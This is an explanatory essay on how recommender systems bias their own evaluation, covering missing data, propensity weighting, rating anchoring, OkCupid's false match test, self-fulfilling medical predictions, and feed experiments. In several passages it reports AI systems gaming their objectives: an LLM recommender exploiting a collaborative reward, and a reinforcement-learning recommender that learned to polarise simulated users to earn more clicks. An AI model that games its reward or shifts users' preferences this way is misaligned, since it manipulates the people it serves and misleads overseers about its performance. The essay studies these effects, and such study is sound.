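A viewer's rating enters the log only if she watches a film and rates it, and she is more likely to do both if she likes it. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that this would happen even without recommenders, because people use trailers, reviews and friends' opinions to avoid films they would dislike. Recommenders make it much worse by selecting which films to show. A missing click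 is also ambiguous, since the viewer may not have known the title was there.

Missing data can reverse the ranking of two systems. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) filled in a full table of ratings for 944 people and 1,683 films, so they knew every system's true error. They then revealed about 5 per cent of the table, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four-star or five-star one. They compared two artificial systems. The first mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the second mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars, about four times the second's 0.026. On the revealed ratings, the first had an error of only 0.011, compared with 0.173 for the second, because the one-star ratings it got wrong were rarely revealed.

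### How retraining can narrow the menu

If a system's prediction for a title is too low, the service rarely shows it, few people respond to it, and the next round of training has little evidence to correct the mistake. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found evidence of this on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform tried to get a randomly chosen group of users to go to bed by boosting videos in which celebrities urged them to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended, and their feeds continued to contain more related content.

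Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and could not detect this until the campaign forced it to show more. Because the assignment was random, the campaign clearly caused the increase, but a week of celebrity videos might also have created a new taste for them.

Few researchers can watch such a loop run for years on a real service, so most simulate it. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the loop made each shopper's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. A few months later, the same team revised the finding about individual diversity in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026). They took purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 Last.fm users, and ran eight recommenders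 on each dataset for 24 simulated months, retraining them monthly. They also varied how often people chose from the recommended list, from never to always.

At the end of the 24 months, people who followed recommendations more often generally had more evenly spread consumption, as the earlier paper had found. But within each run, individual diversity fell steadily. Following recommendations raised people's starting diversity but did not stop the decline.

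The decline is weaker evidence against recommenders than it seems. Barlacchi and colleagues report it at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. The simulated people chose on their own from a list of 40 per cent generally popular items and 40 per cent items they had often consumed before. That rule could narrow their consumption even without a recommender.

The effect on total demand depended on the recommender and the market. The team measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. For one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On the Last.fm data the changes were small, and a simple method, which recommends items similar to those a person already has, brought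 new listeners to obscure artists.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, tested newer recommenders that write out a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. They used language models to simulate 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, and retrained the recommenders after each of 15 rounds. The newer recommenders generally narrowed the range of items shoppers saw less than two traditional ones did, and larger models kept more niche items in circulation. However, real shoppers can leave without buying, while every simulated shopper had to pick one item from the list in each round, so the recommenders received a purchase as feedback however poor the options were.

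An accuracy score may not reveal that the system has narrowed the options. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes a recommender built on a language model and rewarded with scores from a collaborative filter, a program that predicts a customer's purchases from those of similar customers. For beauty products, this training cut the number of items that the system ranked first for at least one customer from 1,317 to 837. The share of customers whose next purchase was among the system's top ten fell only from 8.51 to 8.43 per cent. Among customers whose next purchase was a moderately popular item, that share fell by 9 to 56 per cent across four test settings.

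Menus can also narrow without a feedback loop. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, considers a service that tries to show viewers what they like but has only a noisy signal of which of two groups each viewer belongs to. If 10 per cent of viewers are in the minority and the signal is useless, the service does best by showing everyone the majority's favourite. It is then right 90 per cent of the time without any information about individual tastes. Haupt proves that if the noise affects both groups in the same way, the minority's favourite never gets more than 10 per cent of recommendations. If the signal identifies the minority more accurately than the majority, the share can be as high as 20 per cent.

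Narrow exposure can also limit what people know about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who learns what she likes from how much she enjoys each bundle of goods. Suppose she overrates comedies by one point, underrates documentaries by one point, and always gets one of each. Her enjoyment matches her expectation on average, so she discovers neither mistake. In the model, she learns more slowly from bundles of already popular goods and faster from combinations that break up the usual pairings.

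### Weighting the rare records

The standard correction for selected data gives more weight to the records that were less likely to exist. The probability that a response enters the log is its *propensity*, and the method is *inverse propensity weighting*. If there are N pairs of a user and a title, δ is the system's error on a pair, and P is the pair's propensity, the weighted estimate of the average error is

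R = (1/N) × Σ δ/P, with the sum running over the recorded pairs.

A pair with a propensity of 0.1 enters the log one time in ten and gets a weight of ten when it does, so on average it contributes its own error. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever rule selected the records, as long as the propensities are correct and none is zero.

Suppose a service wants to know its average error for one viewer over a catalogue of 1,000 titles. On half of them its error is 0.2, and it shows each with probability 0.9. On the other half its error is 1.0, and it shows each with probability 0.1. If she responds to everything she sees, the log will on average look like this:

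| Titles | Error | Propensity | Records | Sum of errors | Sum after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 often shown | 0.2 | 0.9 | 450 | 90 | 100 |
| 500 rarely shown | 1.0 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 | 500 |

The plain average over the 500 records is 140/500 = 0.28. The weighted estimate is 600/1,000 = 0.6, which equals the true average over the catalogue.

Weighting also removes the reward for choosing easy menus. If the service changes the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the plain average falls to about 0.21 even though no prediction has improved, while the weighted estimate is still 0.6 on average.

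Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on songs that 15,400 Yahoo users had chosen to rate, and checked the results against ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting the training data cut the squared error on the random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test with 290 people shopping for coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. Estimating the propensities for the songs required a small sample of the random ratings, so the correction relied partly on ratings of songs that users had not chosen.

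Weighting cannot correct for titles that the service never shows, because their propensity is zero and the log contains no errors to weight. If a system always fills the page with its ten highest predictions, most of the catalogue has zero propensity. To avoid this, the service has to choose part of the menu at random, which means showing some viewers titles they probably won't like. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that this can be worthwhile when a system is unsure what someone will like, because more varied menus can improve its learning and give neglected items a fairer chance.

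Small propensities also make the weighted estimate less reliable. When the service shows the difficult half of the catalogue with probability 0.1, the estimate typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.07. With probability 0.01, only about five difficult titles appear in the log, each counts a hundred times, and the typical error is about 0.22. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N often makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias.

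The propensities may be wrong. If the service believes it shows the difficult titles with probability 0.2 but the real figure is 0.1, its estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.35. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, even poor estimates of the propensities did no worse than ignoring selection. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019), however, reports that the quality of the resulting recommendations depends heavily on how engineers estimate the propensities, and that the estimates become very unstable when selection is severe.

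When people choose among several options, each choice depends on what else was available, so the service has to weight whole menus. A catalogue of 100,000 titles allows more than 10⁴³ different menus of ten, and almost all of them will never be seen. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore modelled only the average features of each Expedia hotel list, such as price and star rating. They also had to assume that their data on each guest's search accounted for which hotels the site showed her. The company that runs a recommender can check such an assumption, but an outsider usually can't. The assumption is doubtful wherever people find their own options by browsing.

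Weighting corrects for which responses are in the log, but not for how the system influenced them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of these methods, notes that they usually assume a user would respond to an item in the same way however the data were collected. Suppose 30 per cent of viewers click a title at the top of the page and 10 per cent click it further down. If the service has only ever shown it at the top, the weighted estimate will be 30 per cent, however carefully engineers calculate the propensities. They could treat each combination of title and position as a separate option and vary the positions at random, but this makes every propensity smaller and the estimates less stable. A predicted rating displayed beside a title can also pull the viewer's own rating towards it, and the weighted average will include that effect.

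## Changing the answer: how a displayed prediction pulls the response towards itself

Many services display a predicted rating beside a film or product and later ask people to rate it. If people adjust their ratings towards the number they saw, the measured error falls, even if the service offers the same items and predicts no better than before. Adomavicius and colleagues use the term *preference pollution* for the effect of a displayed recommendation on the rating someone gives after experiencing the item. This effect can occur without any lasting change in taste, but it violates the assumption, on which services rely, that people's preferences are independent of the recommendations they see.

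### Ratings that follow the display

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that people tend to shift their ratings towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it is accurate. They asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, report that these people were highly consistent when they saw no prediction, but when they saw a false prediction one point above or below their old rating, their new ratings tended to shift in the same direction. Cosley and colleagues also found that users can detect systems that manipulate predictions, but users' suspicions don't appear in an accuracy score.

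People were recalling films from the past, so they may have relied on the displayed number because their memory had faded. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore ran three laboratory experiments in which people rated something they had just experienced. In one, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode, which none of them had seen before. The researchers showed most of them a made-up predicted rating of 1.5 or 4.5 stars.

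| How people saw the prediction | Average rating after a display of 1.5 | Average rating after a display of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system still "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. Showing the prediction after the episode had about the same effect as showing it before, which suggests that people adjust when they turn their experience into a number, rather than enjoying the episode more because the prediction was high. They also take the source into account, since the difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

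Someone who is unsure how much she liked an episode might reasonably treat a good system's prediction as evidence and move her rating towards it. But her rating then partly repeats the prediction, so it is no longer an independent check on the system.

The other two experiments used a real recommender. In one, most of the 197 participants saw the system's prediction before watching a television programme. The researchers had raised the prediction by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5 stars or left it alone. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 stars above the system's real prediction, and people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 stars below. The two averages differed by 0.52 stars, or about 0.17 stars for each star of difference in the displayed prediction.

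The effect was twice as large for jokes. Sixty-one people each rated 40 jokes with predictions beside them, and the researchers had shifted 30 of those predictions by between half a star and one and a half stars. Ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of shift, and the relationship was roughly linear. The correlation between shift and rating varied widely across people, from −0.27 to 0.87. In their 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues give 0.35 as the typical size of the effect. They report the same direction for films, television, songs and jokes, though the television result suggests that the size varies more than the direction.

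### Prices, displays and lists

Participants in laboratory studies have no money at stake when they rate items, so they may have had little reason to rate carefully. Adomavicius and colleagues describe experiments that gave participants a reason by letting them buy songs at a price they named, up to 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised what people would pay by almost 20 per cent, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Because participants saw ratings in stars and answered in cents, they can't simply have copied the number.

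Copying does seem to add to the effect, though. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying a predicted rating for a joke, including precise numbers, vague numbers, stars and graphics. They raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star, then compared the ratings that followed. The effect appeared with all seven displays, but the gap between the two sets of ratings was largest for a precise number, at 0.80 stars, and smallest for a display with only two possible values, at 0.45. The two graphical displays had gaps of 0.48 and 0.49.

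A second experiment varied the format of people's answers as well as the format of the display. When both used numbers or both used graphics, the gap was 0.79 or 0.70 stars. When one used numbers and the other graphics, it was 0.55 or 0.49. Services have often used the same format for both, and the paper reproduces pages from IMDb, Netflix and Rotten Tomatoes that placed the system's rating next to the control where users entered their own.

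Leaving out the predicted rating reduces its pull on responses more than redesigning how it is displayed. Labelling a list as a person's top recommendations had no detectable effect on their later ratings when the list showed no predicted ratings, but adding predictions brought the effect back. Other users' average ratings influenced people's ratings about as strongly as personal predictions did, and showing both had no larger effect than showing one. A list without predicted ratings can still affect clicks and purchases.

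### What the pull does to the score

Write t for the rating a viewer would have given without a display, p for the displayed prediction and a for the fraction of the distance she moves towards it. Her rating is then

r = t + a(p − t), and the measured error is p − r = (1 − a)(p − t).

If a is 0.35, the measured error is 65 per cent of the true error, and the squared error is 0.65², or about 42 per cent. For example, a viewer who would have given a film 3 stars sees a prediction of 4 and gives it 3.35. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.42, although the prediction is still one star above the rating she would have given without seeing it.

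This calculation probably overstates the gain. The 2011 paper gives the averages and spreads of the joke ratings, which allow a rough comparison. The average squared difference between people's ratings and the system's prediction was about 1.15 when no prediction was displayed and about 0.98 when an unaltered prediction was displayed, a fall of only 14 per cent. In the television experiment, the same measure was slightly higher with the prediction displayed, at 0.94 compared with 0.90.

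The error fell much more when the displayed prediction was consistently wrong. A prediction 1.5 stars above the system's real one would have had a squared error of about 3.5 on jokes that people rated without a display, but its error was about 1.8 on jokes they rated after seeing the inflated number. The comparison is imprecise because the jokes differed, but this pull seems to reduce the error from a consistent exaggeration more than the error from scatter. One reason may be that much of the scatter comes from people themselves. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) notes that the same person rates the same item differently on different occasions.

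The pull also gives the system already in use an advantage over any replacement. Suppose a service tests a new model on ratings it collected while displaying the old model's predictions. Both models have a true average squared error of 1, and their errors are unrelated. With a pull of 35 per cent, the old model's measured error is 0.42, while the new model's is 1.12 because the ratings contain part of the old model's error. Even if the new model's true squared error were only 0.5, its measured error would be 0.62, still higher than the old model's.

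Researchers who use language models to help label text face the same difficulty. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared GPT-4's labels for a set of quotes with labels that people had chosen unaided. The model's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong labels, was 0.47. It scored significantly higher against labels that people had chosen after seeing a model's suggestions, even though several people had reviewed each one.

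Retraining can eventually remove the error if the service displays exactly what it has learned. A prediction of 4 stars for a 3-star film produces ratings of 3.35, and displaying 3.35 to similar viewers produces ratings of about 3.12. The pull slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, because only a prediction of 3 produces ratings that match it. If the service always adds a star to what it has learned, perhaps to sell more, its learned estimate settles about 0.54 stars too high and its display about 1.54 stars too high. Adomavicius and colleagues warned in 2011 that retailers could exploit the effect in this way, but left open how far repeated exaggeration could pull people's ratings.

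### OkCupid's false match percentages

The dating site OkCupid calculates a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to a series of questions. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a blog post by one of the site's founders, reports that the percentage predicted relationships very well by the company's internal measures. But the staff suspected that "maybe it works just because we tell people it does". To find out, they told some pairs with a 30 per cent match that it was 90 per cent, and some pairs with a 90 per cent match that it was 30 per cent. They counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation, and told users the correct figures afterwards. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* gives the chance that a first message led to a conversation:

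| True match | Displayed match | Chance of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

Normally the site displays the percentage it has calculated, so its records contain only pairs like those in the top and bottom rows. From those rows, good matches appear twice as likely to talk, a difference of ten points. Adding the middle rows allows a comparison between good and bad matches who saw the same percentage. Good matches were six points more likely to talk when both groups saw 30 per cent, and three points more likely when both saw 90 per cent. The match percentage did help predict who would get on, but the display accounted for four to seven of the ten points.

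Rudder published no sample sizes or margins of error, so those figures are less certain than they look. His conclusion that the "myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth" depends on comparing 17 per cent with 16. People also sent more first messages when the displayed match percentage was high, so the pairs who got as far as a first message may have differed from row to row.

The test can't show that the display made people like each other, either. Four messages may reflect trust in the site as much as attraction. One reader replied to the post that she had gone on dates with matches who bored her because their scores, all above 90 per cent, made her hope things would improve. The test also did not follow couples long enough to tell whether their relationships lasted.

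### Errors that produce no warning

OkCupid discovered how much the display mattered only by showing false percentages. Most organisations never run such a test and instead look for mistakes when a prediction turns out wrong. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that this check misses self-fulfilling predictions, because acting on them produces the predicted outcome. They call this an error without an error signal.

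In one example, a software bug makes a city's predictions of crime hotspots essentially random. One police captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots, where the officers record more crime, so the predictions look good. A second captain rotates officers through the hotspots without changing the number on patrol. The predictions fail, which gives her reason to investigate. A third captain sends officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress. The predictions fail there too, because fewer officers are present to record crime. All three captains receive equally useless predictions, but only the first captain's records appear to confirm them.

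Extra patrols may change how much crime the police record without changing how much occurs. King and Mertens distinguish this from cases where acting on a prediction changes the thing predicted, as when a teacher's high expectations improve a pupil's work. The difference matters for detection because a survey of victims could show that the hotspots were no more dangerous than other streets, whereas a better exam would only confirm that the pupil had improved.

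King and Mertens accept that a careful police captain might foresee the effect of her patrols, but point out that organisations often rely on predictions because they don't understand the system well. Comparing predictions with outcomes may then be the best quality control they have. King and Mertens add that companies often separate the analysts who make predictions from the managers who act on them, which leaves nobody in a good position to notice the connection.

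### A model that ranks patients well and harms them

A real medical outcome can still mislead people about the quality of a forecast. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Its new model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive that long. The hospital therefore stops treating these patients, although they benefited most from radiotherapy because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

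Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by *discrimination*, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In an invented example, the two kinds of tumour are equally common, and when everybody gets treatment, six-month survival is 70 per cent for slow-growing tumours and 50 per cent for fast-growing ones. If patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, their survival falls to 30 per cent. Overall survival then drops from 60 to 50 per cent, but discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the difference between the groups has grown.

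Squared error would not reveal the harm. If the model forecasts 70 and 50 per cent, its average error is 0.23 both before and after the change, since a forecast of 50 per cent has an error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Once engineers retrain it to forecast 30 per cent for fast-growing tumours, the average error falls to 0.21.

Discrimination can also improve when patients benefit. Another hospital might have treated nobody, then used the same model to start treating patients with slow-growing tumours, raising their survival from 65 to 70 per cent. Survival in the two groups would then be 70 and 30 per cent, the same as at the hospital that withdrew treatment, and discrimination would again have improved. We can tell which hospital's patients gained only if we know whom each hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that discrimination never falls when there are two groups,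 the past policy was to treat everybody or nobody, the treatment helps both groups, and doctors now give it only to the group with the better forecast.

A check on *calibration* would detect the change at first, because half of the patients with a forecast of 50 per cent should survive and here only 30 per cent do. But a model that saved patients would also fail this check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the harmful case, retraining can restore calibration without restoring anyone's treatment.

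A fixed rule can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, and the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in that group, their survival may worsen because they cannot get the treatment. ECMO might later improve enough to be worthwhile for them, but the hospital would have no treated cases from which to learn this.

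### When influence lowers the score

Influence can also make predictions fail. People who expect a five-star film may be disappointed and rate it lower than they would have without the prediction. Earlier work, described in a 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues, proposed that people conform to past ratings close to an item's quality but react against those far from it. This conjecture still needs experiments. In the joke experiment, ratings still moved towards the displayed prediction when it was 1.5 stars away from the system's real one.

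Like squared error, a medical model's discrimination can get worse because doctors used its predictions well. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10 per cent risk. A model identifies the high-risk patients, and medication halves their risk to 20 per cent. The model's discrimination falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups have become more alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw such a model for poor performance. They also criticise guidance from medical regulators in the United States and Europe for focusing on predictive performance in the monitoring it calls for once a model is in use. Such monitoring would also make the radiotherapy model look better after its use had shortened patients' lives.

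## Changing the users: shifting tastes and shifting who stays

An easy menu or a displayed prediction can raise the score without changing what the viewer wants. A system may also change what its users want or which people use it. These changes last longer and affect the responses to every later menu.

Suppose a system predicts which of two titles each of a service's 1,200 viewers will pick. Half the viewers are fans of a single genre, and the system predicts their picks correctly 90 per cent of the time. The other half have mixed tastes, and it predicts their picks correctly 60 per cent of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If months of crime dramas turn 300 of the mixed viewers into crime fans, accuracy rises to 82.5 per cent. If nobody's taste changes but 400 of the mixed viewers get bored and cancel, accuracy also rises to 82.5 per cent. In both cases, the system predicts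 each kind of viewer only as well as before.

The service could distinguish changing tastes from departing users by following the same people over time. Accuracy rises for individual viewers when their tastes change, whereas only the average rises when people leave. Cancellations reduce total hours watched, so a service that scores itself on hours has a reason to keep its mixed viewers, while one that averages accuracy over its current users does not. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the distinction between changing tastes and departing users to David Krueger and colleagues, who study *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour.

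### Russell's claim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms are typically designed to maximise clicks. Russell argues that changing people's preferences to make them more predictable achieves this better than showing them what they already like, because a service can then show them items they will reliably click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so on his account the algorithms learn to make people more extreme. Russell presents this as already happening, and lists the resurgence of fascism among its consequences.

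A viewer who never clicks is perfectly predictable, but she adds nothing to the score of a service that counts clicks. Such a service gains from viewers with a strong taste for something it can supply plenty of.

Russell's claim has three parts: recommended content changes what people want, the changes make people easier to predict, and systems produce the changes because doing so raises the score. Each part needs its own evidence. A feed might change people's opinions without making them more predictable, or it might make them more predictable only as a side effect of showing them whatever gets clicks today.

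### A causal diagram of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to work out how a recommender could increase its reward by changing its users. In the simplest version, a recommendation affects the record of the user's clicks, and the record determines the reward. This version leaves out the user's interests, which they illustrate with two imaginary students, Alice and Bob. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

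The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's actual interests and opinions. These affect her clicks, and what she reads can change them. Adding this variable creates a second path to the reward:

recommendation → hidden opinion → later clicks → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender trained by reinforcement learning uses this path. User tampering is learnable if changing users' hidden opinions would raise the expected reward. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Like Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies, the second definition depends on a comparison with a world that nobody can observe, although researchers can switch the effect off in a simulation.

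### A recommender that polarised simulated users

To see whether a learner would find the second path, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click. The five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
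|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on posts from her own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. They based this rule on research in which seeing many opposing views often made people more polarised.

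The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action in each situation. Its only inputs were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on. With left-wing users, it learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it tested what the user liked, mostly by showing left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. It then showed mostly left-wing posts for the rest of the sequence. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user what she already liked. The same phases appeared with new users who had not been part of its training.

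Showing the strong-left user right-wing posts first can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by exactly 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts in a row would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts would get less than one click but raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the 75 per cent limit, and 23 left-wing posts after them would get about 17. Near the end of the sequence, the same tactic would reduce total clicks, because too few posts would remain to make up for the clicks lost on the right-wing ones.

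The user in this example first becomes harder to predict, then easier. Even a forecast that gives her true chance of clicking has an expected squared error of 0.24 when that chance is 40 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.19 at 75 per cent. A mild push towards her own side would therefore increase clicks but make the forecasts slightly less accurate.

The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use this path when it exists, but it can't show that the path exists in real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed it into the simulated users. The gain from using the path may also be small. A much simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with the one that had earned the most clicks per post, collected similar rewards. Its random phase would also have polarised people a little. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this result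 worrying because training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy even though a less harmful one did about as well.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

Ideally, a company would find out how a recommender changes people before releasing it. The company's log contains what people saw and chose, but not what they wanted. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate the changes from such a log. They train a model to read a user's history and output a range of likely preferences for her next visit. A fixed rule, the logit formula for choices from a menu, turns these preferences into predicted choices. The model learns how preferences change as training adjusts it until the predicted choices match those in the log.

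To test a new recommender, the engineers let it pick a menu for a simulated user. They then draw her choice from the model's predictions, add the menu and the choice to her history, and repeat. Averaging over many runs gives an estimate of where people's preferences would end up. Carroll and colleagues compare this with where preferences would go if the menus were random, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A service could also penalise a recommender during training for moving people's preferences away from that path.

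The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each preference and each item was a direction on a circle, and an item was worth more to a user the closer its direction was to her own. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences lay in two regions of the circle chose more consistently. A user at the centre of one region was about 7 times as likely to pick a perfect match as an equally available item pointing the opposite way, and a user at the centre of the other was about 3,000 times as likely. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users into these regions.

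A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users far from their original tastes and concentrated them in one part of the circle. One trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. With random menus, people mostly drifted towards a different region. The table gives the total value of the items that people chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used to judge the items | Immediate training | Long-term training |
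|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those they would have had with random menus | 2.01 | −1.09 |

By users' original standards, the items they ended up choosing were worth almost nothing. A service that measured only current engagement would still conclude from the 7.49 that long-term training had worked best.

The estimation method detected the problem but understated it. When Carroll and colleagues used it to evaluate the long-term recommender, it estimated the recommender's value, judged by users' starting preferences, at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. With real users, a company could check the predicted choices but not the preferences behind them, and different preferences can lead to the same choices. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They assumed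 that some tastes make people more consistent, so the simulation is no evidence that this is true of real tastes.

### When preferences amplify

Preferences can become more extreme even if the system doesn't plan ahead. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommender that only fits its predictions to people's latest responses. It gives each item a score s for a user and predicts that she will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability is 50 per cent when the score is zero, and approaches 0 per cent for large negative scores and 100 per cent for large positive ones. The higher an item's score, the more often the system shows it.

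Their key assumption is that users run slightly ahead of the predictions. The true probability that a user likes an item is

σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily she is influenced, and α is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift r(s) has the same sign as s, so she likes high-scoring items more than the system predicts and low-scoring items less.

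For example, if γ is 0.5 and an item's score is 0.5, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance that she likes it, but the true chance is 79 per cent. The system learns from her responses and raises the score, but the true chance then rises above the new prediction too. With a score of −0.5, the prediction is 38 per cent and the true chance 21 per cent, so the score falls. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items are varied enough, the process can settle only when the system has no information about her tastes and gives every item a score of zero. From any other starting point, the numbers that represent her tastes keep growing in overall magnitude. In their simulations, including some based on real film and song ratings, users came to like or dislike almost every item with near certainty.

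The feedback loop in this model therefore makes people easier to predict, even though no part of the system searches for ways to change them. The result depends on the assumption that people drift in whichever direction the system predicts. The drift also weakens quickly. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88 per cent and the true chance is only half a percentage point higher. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that preferences keep growing but do not establish how fast.

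They also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos in a week were likely to contain borderline nudity, then cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these users and left another 37,000 alone. The first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, but it suggests that the recommender had been showing these users more borderline videos than was good for engagement, so if a feedback loop was responsible, it was lowering engagement.

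### Do feeds change what people think?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how often recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Large experiments have since measured a related effect, on political opinions. Political opinions differ from tastes in videos, but they are central to Russell's claim. A click on a new channel may not show a change in taste, since the person may simply have learned that the channel exists, whereas researchers can measure opinions in surveys without relying on the platform's score.

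The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that these changes altered what people saw but had smaller, less consistent effects on their attitudes.

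Removing an algorithm may not reveal how it affected people when they started using it. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, an experiment reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on those who started with it.

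Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Some of the lasting effect may therefore come from what users saw in their feeds rather than from a change in their views. The two groups also differed from the start. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not X's default, and they may have been easier to influence than people who had used the algorithm for years.

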